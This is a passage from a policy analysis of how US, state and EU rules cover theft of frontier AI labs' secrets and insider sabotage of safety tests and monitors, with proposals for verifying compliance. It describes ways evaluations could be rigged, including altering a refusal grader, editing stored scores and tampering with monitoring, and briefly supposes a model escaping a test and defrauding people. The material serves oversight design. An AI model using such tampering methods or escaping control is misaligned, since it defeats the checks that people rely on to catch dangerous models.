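The code's promise to whistleblowers is broader in one way than California's protection. Signatories commit not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person learned it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. That seems to include contractors, who often have the same access as employees. From August 2026, people with employment contracts under EU law also have enforceable protection through the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. Most researchers at the large American laboratories presumably don't have such contracts, so they would have to rely on the company's promise and on state law.

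### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Theft and sabotage are particularly serious during internal use because the model may have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a federal bill apply to internally used models, and finds that coverage is incomplete in all four.

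California and New York require companies to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively", so it is unclear when the requirement applies. The word could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much of the company's work depends on it. A developer could therefore describe months of heavy use as continued testing.

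In Europe, the rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this includes building the model into the company's own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. Kwon and Casper conclude that most frontier models in internal use would fall under the Act, because using a model for real work normally involves connecting it to tools and company systems.

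They also say that for purely internal models, regulators would mainly see a company's high-level safety framework, because the detailed report on each model is due only when the company places that model on the market. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Nobody has tested the point, and a company that wanted to avoid the report could argue that it isn't due.

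A second problem is that internal models change constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more than the system the company assessed, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. California and New York require large developers to send a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. But an insider could sabotage a model through a series of small changes well before the next summary, and the summary would leave out any changes the company hadn't detected.

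The third problem is that regulators depend on the company for nearly everything they know. They can learn about a public chatbot from customers' complaints and researchers' tests, but not about an internal model. New York's register will name the developers but not the models they use. The quarterly reports are summaries, so officials don't see the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

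Kwon and Casper briefly note that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal AI system toward harmful goals. If that employee had also tampered with the system's monitoring, the company would report in good faith that nothing was wrong, and the state would have no independent way to check. Illinois has since passed a law under which auditors will be able to see unredacted documents and examine a company's controls directly, but the first audits are not due until 2028.

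## What does the United States federal government require?

As of 1 December 2026, no federal law requires frontier developers as a group to protect their algorithmic secrets or look for insider sabotage. Federal law punishes people who steal secrets or damage computers, and restricts some transfers of technology abroad. The government otherwise mostly asks AI companies to cooperate, but it can impose security terms on companies that sell to it.

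### The law against stealing secrets

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a federal crime to steal a trade secret. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court. A judge can order the thief to stop using the secret and to pay damages, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious.

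Both laws define a trade secret the same way. The definition covers business, scientific and technical information in any form, which includes an unpublished training method. The information must be valuable because other people don't know it, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

Courts decide what is reasonable from the circumstances, and they don't expect perfect security. In *duPont v. Christopher*, a 1970 case under Texas law, photographers flew over a half-built duPont chemical plant and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The appeals court sided with duPont even though it had not hidden the site from the air, because covering it would have been enormously expensive. An AI company with confidentiality agreements, passwords and some limits on access would probably meet the standard. Those measures are close to RAND's levels 1 and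 2, which are not meant to stop a foreign intelligence service.

A company that takes no reasonable measures doesn't break either law. If a developer left its best training recipe on a publicly readable server and an employee took the recipe to a rival, the developer would face no fine for carelessness, but it would probably lose its lawsuit because the recipe would not count as a trade secret. Prosecutors would have a similar problem, since the criminal law uses the same definition.

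The condition gives companies a reason to guard secrets they might want to sue over, but that reason is weak when the likely thief is a foreign state, which is unlikely to pay damages. Courts consider only whether the owner protected its property, not whether losing a technique could help someone build a weapon. These laws give a company rights against thieves but don't oblige it to protect anything for the public's sake, and it can even publish its own secrets.

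Trade secret rights also have limits. A competitor may lawfully discover a technique independently or work it out from a product on sale. An employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity would do little to protect an employee who reported that her employer guarded its secrets badly, because poor protection alone is not usually illegal.

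The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes sabotage but does not require employers to look for it. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer system without authorization, and damage includes harm to the integrity of data or programs. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT administrator had deleted hundreds of his employer's files and tampered with its alerts before he resigned. He argued that his job gave him permission to delete files, but the appeals court upheld his conviction. An engineer who secretly rewrote a safety test might be guilty by the same reasoning.

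### Do export controls cover training techniques?

Export controls probably don't cover most unpublished training techniques. The Commerce Department's rules apply to technical information as well as goods, and sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. But the strictest rules cover the technology needed to develop or produce listed items, such as advanced chips. A developer may therefore need a licence to export a chip's design details but not a general method for training language models. Sending unlisted technology to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company can still require a licence.

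In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule adding the weights of the most powerful closed models to its export control list. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would not have covered training techniques.

More recent efforts have focused on hardware. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 16 November the department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Export rules bind AI companies, but they mainly forbid handing over controlled technology, and a company whose technology a spy has stolen has not normally exported it.

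### Federal measures aimed at AI developers

The main federal measures and bills differ in whether they bind anyone and in how they treat insiders.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | In force as policy | No company | Recommends helping companies with insider threats |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | In force | Federal agencies; developers choose whether to take part | Protects models that developers share with the government |
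| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Nobody, legally | Promises internal controls, which could include checks on insiders |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1513 | Enacted | The Pentagon, then its AI contractors | Insider threats appeared in a draft |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Not enacted as a separate bill | The National Security Agency | Asks for advice on insider threats, including vetting |
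| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Large developers | Covers tampering with weights, whoever does it |

The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's plan for keeping the American lead in AI, recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. White House officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The recommendation is broad enough to include algorithmic secrets, but it doesn't require companies to accept the agencies' help.

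### What "insider-risk" means in the 2026 order

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

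The order's clause on government access makes that access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements. The most natural reading is that these requirements protect what a developer hands over, for example from an official who tries to copy the model. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq also reads the clause as protecting developers who take part, with the details left to the agencies. The order doesn't require a developer to vet its own staff or monitor its own systems.

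The framework itself may go further, but the government had not published it by early August. At that time Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that volunteered would have to restrict its own staff's access, though only to the submitted model and only during the review. It would still not have to protect the research behind the model.

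The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court. If an official leaked a submitted model, the developer would have to rely on some other law or a separate agreement. This matters because the government already receives sensitive models through other voluntary arrangements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, and that developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so CAISI could test for national security risks. These versions might be more attractive to thieves than the ones on sale.

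The accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, the technology companies that signed it with the president agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could use its internal controls to look for sabotage, but it would face no penalty under the accord for failing to do so, because the accord is legally unenforceable.

### Rules for companies that sell to the Pentagon

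The federal measure most likely to bind some developers soon is a purchasing rule, Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. It directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for its AI technologies and to weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

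According to another article on Mondaq, the department must put the finished framework into its procurement rules and contractor certification programme. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department will then have to comply. GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the matching section of a draft as a response to insider threats and supply-chain risks.

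A developer can avoid these rules by not selling to the Pentagon. The framework also focuses on technology the department acquires, so it may do little to secure research on a model the developer never sells to the department. It might still improve security more widely, because a developer may find it cheaper to run one secure system than two.

The next defence bill was unfinished on 1 December. The House had passed its version, but a Senate vote in July to begin debate had failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities at the Defense Department, but the programme would cover a much narrower group than frontier developers. Lau and colleagues report a bipartisan push to include chip export limits in the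 final bill.

### The NSA's security playbook

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have dealt with algorithmic secrets more directly than any enacted law. It would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft by foreign states and other well-resourced attackers. The bill defines theft to include taking "core algorithmic insights" and names insider threats as one means of theft.

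The NSA would have to identify which information would most help a thief develop advanced AI, including insights into training, running and engineering the systems. This would help companies decide which secrets matter, a decision RAND leaves to each company. An intelligence agency might judge better than a company what a foreign rival lacks, but it would need the company's help to understand the techniques.

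The playbook would also cover whether some levels of security require substantial government involvement. As part of this, the NSA would describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, with staff vetting, security clearances and measures against spies. Under the bill, the part on security levels doesn't authorize or require any regulation. Companies would receive unclassified guidelines, while the most sensitive analysis could go into a classified annex.

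The Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), replaces the playbook with "security guidance" and drops the hypothetical government project. It also covers sabotage, and the integrity and availability of AI systems as well as their confidentiality. The NSA's guidance would have to include ways to mitigate insider threats, such as vetting. Because the bill is concerned with foreign attackers, an employee who sabotaged a safety test over a private grievance would fall outside its main purpose, though good vetting and access controls might still stop that employee.

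Neither version would require companies to follow the advice. The Senate bill had not become law when AGORA collected its text in February 2026 (*Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, 2025). But Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act has the same heading as the bill's main section, "Artificial intelligence security guidance" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*), so Congress had probably enacted part of the idea by then.

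Published summaries disagree about the scope of section 6601. Legis1 describes it as an order to the NSA's director to develop guidance on protecting AI systems. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes guidance specifically for AI that the intelligence agencies use. Section 6601 would partly substitute for the Readiness Act under the first reading, but under the second it would not give private developers the help proposed in that bill. Under either reading, the section requires work from the government and imposes no duty on developers.

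### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Of the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to imposing a general security duty. Its lead House sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, as California does. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the plans, so a company could no longer comply by honestly describing weak security.

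Under the bill, a company counts as large if it meets three tests. It must have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous three years, it and its affiliates must also have earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that spent billions but had no revenue would therefore not count as large. The spending test averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

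The plan must cover how the company protects "nonpublic model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfer. "Nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased" because it plainly includes the secret weights of a model that customers already use online. The bill omits California's phrase about "internal or external parties", but an employee can also make an unauthorized change. Like the state laws, the bill doesn't extend this protection to training techniques or the code that scores a safety test.

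The bill would require companies to report unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which California doesn't require. But like California's law, it generally wouldn't require them to report an employee who disabled a safety monitor.

Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The July text would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. Its sponsors say this is aimed at laws like California's, so a weak federal rule could displace a stronger state one.

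That may change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

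### Other proposals since the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new majorities may favour stricter rules. But Democrats will have only 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and President Trump could veto anything Congress passes.

On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who had also sponsored the Readiness Act, and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. Developers would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deployment. The NSA would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, but not whether the company's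 security is weak. The review could make algorithmic secrets harder to protect, because one agency would hold descriptions of how companies train their models.

Two other ideas would deal more directly with sabotage. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The penalties might deter a saboteur but wouldn't help a company find one. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to promptly report failures of critical safeguards, among other incidents. If a bill adopted that wording without an exception for human causes, developers would also have to report failures caused by employee sabotage.

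House Republicans have proposed narrower measures. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but would have no regulatory power. Another bill would help federal agencies limit each AI agent on their networks to the access its job requires, monitor it and shut it off. A company might treat agents as insiders in a similar way, but the bill would apply only to the federal government's civilian systems.

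The federal government has responded to the recorder at OpenAI mainly by prosecuting Alfozan under a law against secretly intercepting conversations. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why the United States must win the race for superintelligence, and promised to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats. The Los Angeles Times noted that the administration had rejected calls to regulate AI on the grounds that regulation would harm growth and competition. But winning the race would not by itself protect a developer's secrets, and thieves have more to gain from a developer that is further ahead.

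### Binding duties or voluntary help?

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues for binding federal standards. It says that letting companies define safety amounts to having no standards, because they can revise their commitments whenever they like. ARI proposes that the government set minimum standards and send examiners to check that companies meet them. One team would watch developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the government in testing models before release because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

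These arguments are mostly about dangerous models. ARI strongly supports federal regulation, but its plan does not make protecting secrets a separate duty. The plan names five kinds of risk that every company must address: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. The list omits theft of algorithmic secrets and sabotage by employees, although an examiner might discover a rigged safety test while checking the results.

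The White House favors cooperation, arguing that burdensome regulation stifles innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed its June order, according to Fortune (2026). The Senate sponsors of the Readiness Act, Todd Young and Mark Kelly, also emphasize what the government can offer. MeriTalk quotes Young as saying the bill would give the NSA the tools and direction to safeguard American innovation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects to the FRONTIER Act's audits and data sharing because they could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

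The case for cooperation is strongest for commercially valuable secrets, because companies already want to keep these from rivals and the NSA knows things about foreign spies that companies don't. It is much weaker for sabotage of safety tests and monitors, where outsiders might suffer most of the harm and a company might prefer not to investigate. NetChoice's objection is a good reason to limit what auditors collect and how they store it, but it isn't evidence that companies will protect the public unless they are required to.

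Voluntary arrangements can also be unstable. SecureWorld reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing and that officials forced out its appointed director after four days. The arrangements are also not always as voluntary as they look. Lawyers writing on Mondaq warn that companies may feel compelled to join the June framework because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers already face a form of compulsion, but without published rules or a clear requirement to protect their secrets or check their safeguards for tampering.

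## How could a regulator check compliance without exposing the secrets?

Checking how well a company guards its secrets can make them easier to steal. If a statute described the most dangerous techniques, a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide what to steal. A detailed public report on a company's defences would help attackers find the gaps, and every inspector who learns a secret is another person who could leak it.

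Besides the danger of giving secrets away, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that legislators would struggle to say in advance which features of an algorithm should bring it under the law. This is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan want a framework that can cover how a company handles its secrets, whatever those secrets are.

An inspector could check how a company handles its secrets without learning what they are. For example, the company might keep a register that gives each secret a codeword, a responsible manager and a list of people with access. The inspector picks 20 codewords and compares each list with the log of who opened the files, without reading the files. If a list has 25 names and 40 people opened the files, the company has broken its own rules.

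But an inspector who never reads a secret can't tell whether the company registered its best ones. The inspector could partly check this by identifying the company's largest experiments from records of computing use and asking which codeword covers each result. Someone who understands the research would still need to judge the answers.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues examined how American regulators and industry bodies get private firms to adopt security standards. They count seven regimes, though their table lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other defence contracts, cloud services for the government, health records and payment cards. They also held 17 interviews in early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and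 some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. The researchers could not say which regime works best because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated firms are.

They conclude that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Compliance tends to suffer when any of these is weak. The office that enforces HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, so it could examine each one much more closely.

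A rigid rule, such as requiring a fence at every site, is easy to check but makes little sense for a university building that holds dangerous chemicals on an open campus. A flexible rule that requires the university to keep intruders out fits better, but an inspector then has to judge whether locks on one building are enough. A duty to protect algorithmic secrets would raise the same difficulty because companies organise their research so differently.

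The evidence is strongest on verification. Defence contractors used to vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found that some did not even use multifactor authentication, such as requiring a code sent to a phone as well as a password. The Pentagon now requires outside assessments of many contractors. Health officials were also surprised by what they found when they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. An AI law that relies on a company's own description of its security could have the same problem.

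Regulators enforce the rules with fines, the loss of licences or contracts, and bad publicity, but usually give firms time to fix a problem first. Regulators can lose their powers. The legal authority for the chemical-plant rules expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch three compliance regimes for AI developers and a fourth option based on voluntary cooperation. They start with protecting model weights and leave the detailed controls for later. The last two columns of the table extend these approaches to algorithmic secrets and insider sabotage, assuming that whoever writes the standards covers both.

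| Model | How it works | What it could verify about secrets | What it could verify about sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress empowers an institute in the Commerce Department to inspect and fine developers | Access lists and logs at every covered developer, and whether government testers can steal a planted file | Whether controls on tests and monitors work, even if the company objects |
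| Authorization for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies pass an outside assessment and renew it, perhaps every two years | The same records, but only at developers that want the business | Tampering with models the government uses, but perhaps not with others |
| Industry consortium | Members agree on standards, accept outside audits and appear in a public register | Whatever members agree to show, which may be little if rivals sit on the committees | The same controls, though the consortium can only expel or publicly name a member |
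| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices, and agencies offer intelligence, simulated attacks and help with vetting | Only what a company volunteers to have tested | Only what a company volunteers to have tested |

RAND expects government-enforced standards to achieve the most security and the widest compliance, at the highest cost to industry. In its example, the strictest tier applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The middle tier requires yearly audits but does not require developers to defend against foreign states.

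Federal agencies can already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the full set of government security controls to the systems on which they build those models. The new scheme for authorizing federal use would address this weakness by examining the developer as well as the cloud.

A consortium might struggle without legal backing. The electricity industry's standards were once voluntary, and some companies didn't fully follow them. The industry body asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress let it penalise violations.

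### Checking a company while limiting what outsiders see

A company can publish a report with the sensitive passages removed and keep the complete version for officials. California's SB 53 allows this and requires the company to keep the full text for five years. The company can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full version on the day of release, so it can later prove that nobody changed the text. It should add a long random number to the text before computing the hash, or outsiders could guess a short missing passage and check the guess against the hash. But the company decides what to remove, and readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph describes a failed safety test or a firewall. Someone outside the company therefore has to read the complete version and have the power to restore passages to the public one.

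An independent auditor could check compliance, including by interviewing staff and comparing the company's written rules with what people actually do. Auditors can work in the company's offices and on its computers, and leave with only their conclusions, so that the audit doesn't create a second copy of the secrets. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites aviation, where developers must document and trace software throughout its life so that the authorities can audit it. Similar records for an AI safety test would link each published score to the exact model, questions and grading code used to produce it.

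The reliability of an audit depends on the auditor's methods and independence. In the payment-card industry, researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Under RAND's model for federal use, each developer would choose its own assessor from an accredited list, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient.

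In a simulated attack, specialists try to break in as a real thief would. Government teams can use classified intelligence to imitate foreign spies, and can keep trying for longer than most private teams. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, once spent eight months on one federal agency, whereas a commercial exercise typically lasts two or three months. The company can plant a worthless file that looks like a secret training recipe, so that the attackers can prove they reached it without seeing a real one. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the company is secure, since a different team might have succeeded. A team of network specialists, for example, may never think of bribing an engineer. The attackers' notes would also be useful to a real thief.

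Confidential incident reports let a regulator warn other developers without embarrassing the victim. Under RAND's government model, developers have 72 hours to report a significant incident, and the regulator publishes only a yearly summary without names. However, there are so few frontier developers that readers might work out which company a summary describes. Confidentiality also means less public pressure on developers. American health officials, by contrast, list every breach affecting more than 500 people on a website that critics call the "wall of shame".

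Inspectors with security clearances can look at material that a company could never show the public. If 50 researchers know a company's best technique, sharing it with five inspectors who are each as likely to leak it as a researcher raises the risk by 10%. But if the same five inspect six companies, one disloyal inspector could leak the secrets of all six. The regulator could reduce this danger by assigning different inspectors to each company. Clearances also restrict whom inspectors can talk to, so the engineers who have to fix a problem might not be allowed to read the full findings.

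Whistleblowers can reveal things that logs don't record, such as a manager's order to ignore an alert. Under RAND's government model, employees can report directly to the regulator, which can then send inspectors. An engineer who reports that a secret is poorly protected may have to describe the secret, so the regulator needs a secure way to receive such reports. Compartmentalizing information makes whistleblowing harder because each employee sees less of what the company does, and because a report is easier to trace when fewer people could have made it.

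### A test of the safety tests

Suppose the law requires a developer to notice unauthorized changes to its safety tests, and an outside auditor has to check whether the developer would notice one. In one test, a model receives 500 dangerous requests, and a grading program marks each answer as a refusal or as help. The auditor plans to make the program count some helpful answers as refusals, as a saboteur might to get a dangerous model approved.

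At the company, only a board member and a security official who doesn't review code know the plan. They give the auditor written permission and the necessary accounts, and make sure nobody uses an altered score to release a model. The auditor makes 12 attempts over three months. In four of them, she submits the change for normal review from an engineer's account. In another four, she uses an administrator's account to skip the review. In the remaining four, she edits the stored scores instead of the program. The company has 14 days to notice each attempt.

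A written policy or a manager's assurance would be weak evidence. The auditor looks for a record, made at the time, that a reviewer rejected the change or that somebody investigated an alert and traced it to the right file. An alert that nobody opened counts as a miss. She checks the record against log fingerprints held by an outsider. She also counts how many legitimate changes staff challenged in the same period. If they challenged nearly all of them, perhaps because a rumour had spread, their success would be little guide to how alert they normally are.

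Suppose the company catches all four changes sent for review, three of the four made by the administrator, and one of the four edits to stored scores. The overall detection rate of 67% is misleading, because a saboteur who knew the system would edit the scores. Four attempts can expose a serious gap, but they are too few to show that a control works. Even catching all four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 47%. To show with the same confidence that the company catches at least 90% of such changes, the auditor would need to make 29 attempts and the company would have to catch them all.

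She learns nothing about the company's training methods from this exercise, and she can replace the dangerous requests with harmless ones. Looking for sabotage therefore conflicts less with secrecy than judging whether a company has identified its most valuable techniques does.

Once the company has fixed the gap, it could tell the public who carried out the audit, who paid for it, what kind of tampering the auditor tried and how many times, and whether the company met the required standard. It should leave out which method worked and how long staff took to notice. The regulator would receive the complete record. If the auditor found that someone really had edited the scores, the company should rerun the affected tests and say publicly which earlier results were wrong.

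### Would secrecy rules hide safety problems?

Some documents contain both a secret and a warning, so a duty to protect secrets could keep safety problems from the public. Suppose a researcher writes a note explaining that a new training method makes models cheaper but more deceptive. The company could classify the whole note, and outsiders would never hear about the deception.

A regulator could require the company to report a method's side effects without explaining how the method works. For example, the company could report that a method with a certain codeword makes models more deceptive, how large the effect is and which models it has affected. This wouldn't always be possible, because a precise description of a side effect can hint at its cause. In difficult cases, an official with security clearance could read the company's full note on the method.

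Companies may also avoid looking for problems they would have to report. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let safety problems persist in Japan's nuclear industry despite formal compliance. They want developers to record which risks they accepted and why, in documents that satisfy outsiders while protecting sensitive details. They argue that such records would reduce a responsible company's legal exposure by showing that it took care.

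That is plausible for a company that acted on its warnings. For a company that ignored them, the same records would be evidence against it, and its lawyers might advise staff to write less down. The law would therefore have to make record-keeping compulsory. A developer also can't count on escaping liability because its rivals are equally careless. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly had none, but the court faulted it because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. A court might take the same view of a developer that never checked its safety tests for tampering.

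A regulator can also encourage honesty by treating companies leniently when they admit to problems. Under RAND's government model, a developer that fails an audit first gets a deadline for repairs, such as 30 days for a critical failure, and pays no penalty if it meets the deadline. But the model's sample penalties do little to discourage concealment. They list late incident reporting as a moderate violation, with a fine of $100,000 to $500,000. A company that thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught would expect to pay at most $100,000 on average, and might take that risk to avoid a scandal. The regulator could treat deliberate delay as wilful negligence, for which the sample penalties start at $10 million. A law meant to encourage honesty should make this explicit, so that hiding a weakness always costs more than admitting it.

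### Private overseers or a public regulator?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary certification scheme in which government-licensed private bodies would do much of the checking. These bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. In return for taking part, developers would receive legal protection covering harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt quickly enough to a technology whose models change almost every week.

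Private bodies would have one advantage for secrecy, since each would see only its own clients' secrets, while a single agency might hold everyone's. But bodies that compete for clients may be tempted to go easy on them, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. Past experience doesn't clearly favour either private or government oversight. The electricity industry's own cybersecurity standards left out some recognised good practices, according to a review that Mitch and colleagues cite, while the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

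The legal protection Ball offers developers also suits customer misuse better than theft or sabotage. A foreign state that trains its own model with a stolen technique is not a customer, and Ball accepts that a developer should probably still be liable if, for example, its model escaped from a test and defrauded people. A private body could still include the protection of secrets and safety tests in its standard, and Ball wants oversight to cover a firm's internal processes and security. But because the scheme is voluntary, a developer could leave if meeting those requirements cost more than the legal protection was worth.

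A public regulator can compel companies to cooperate and can use classified intelligence, but it may lack people who understand the newest systems. It could hire that expertise by assigning a licensed private auditor to each company and collecting the fee itself, so that developers do not choose their own examiners. Officials would still receive incident reports and arrange simulated attacks, and could send their own inspectors if an auditor's findings looked doubtful.
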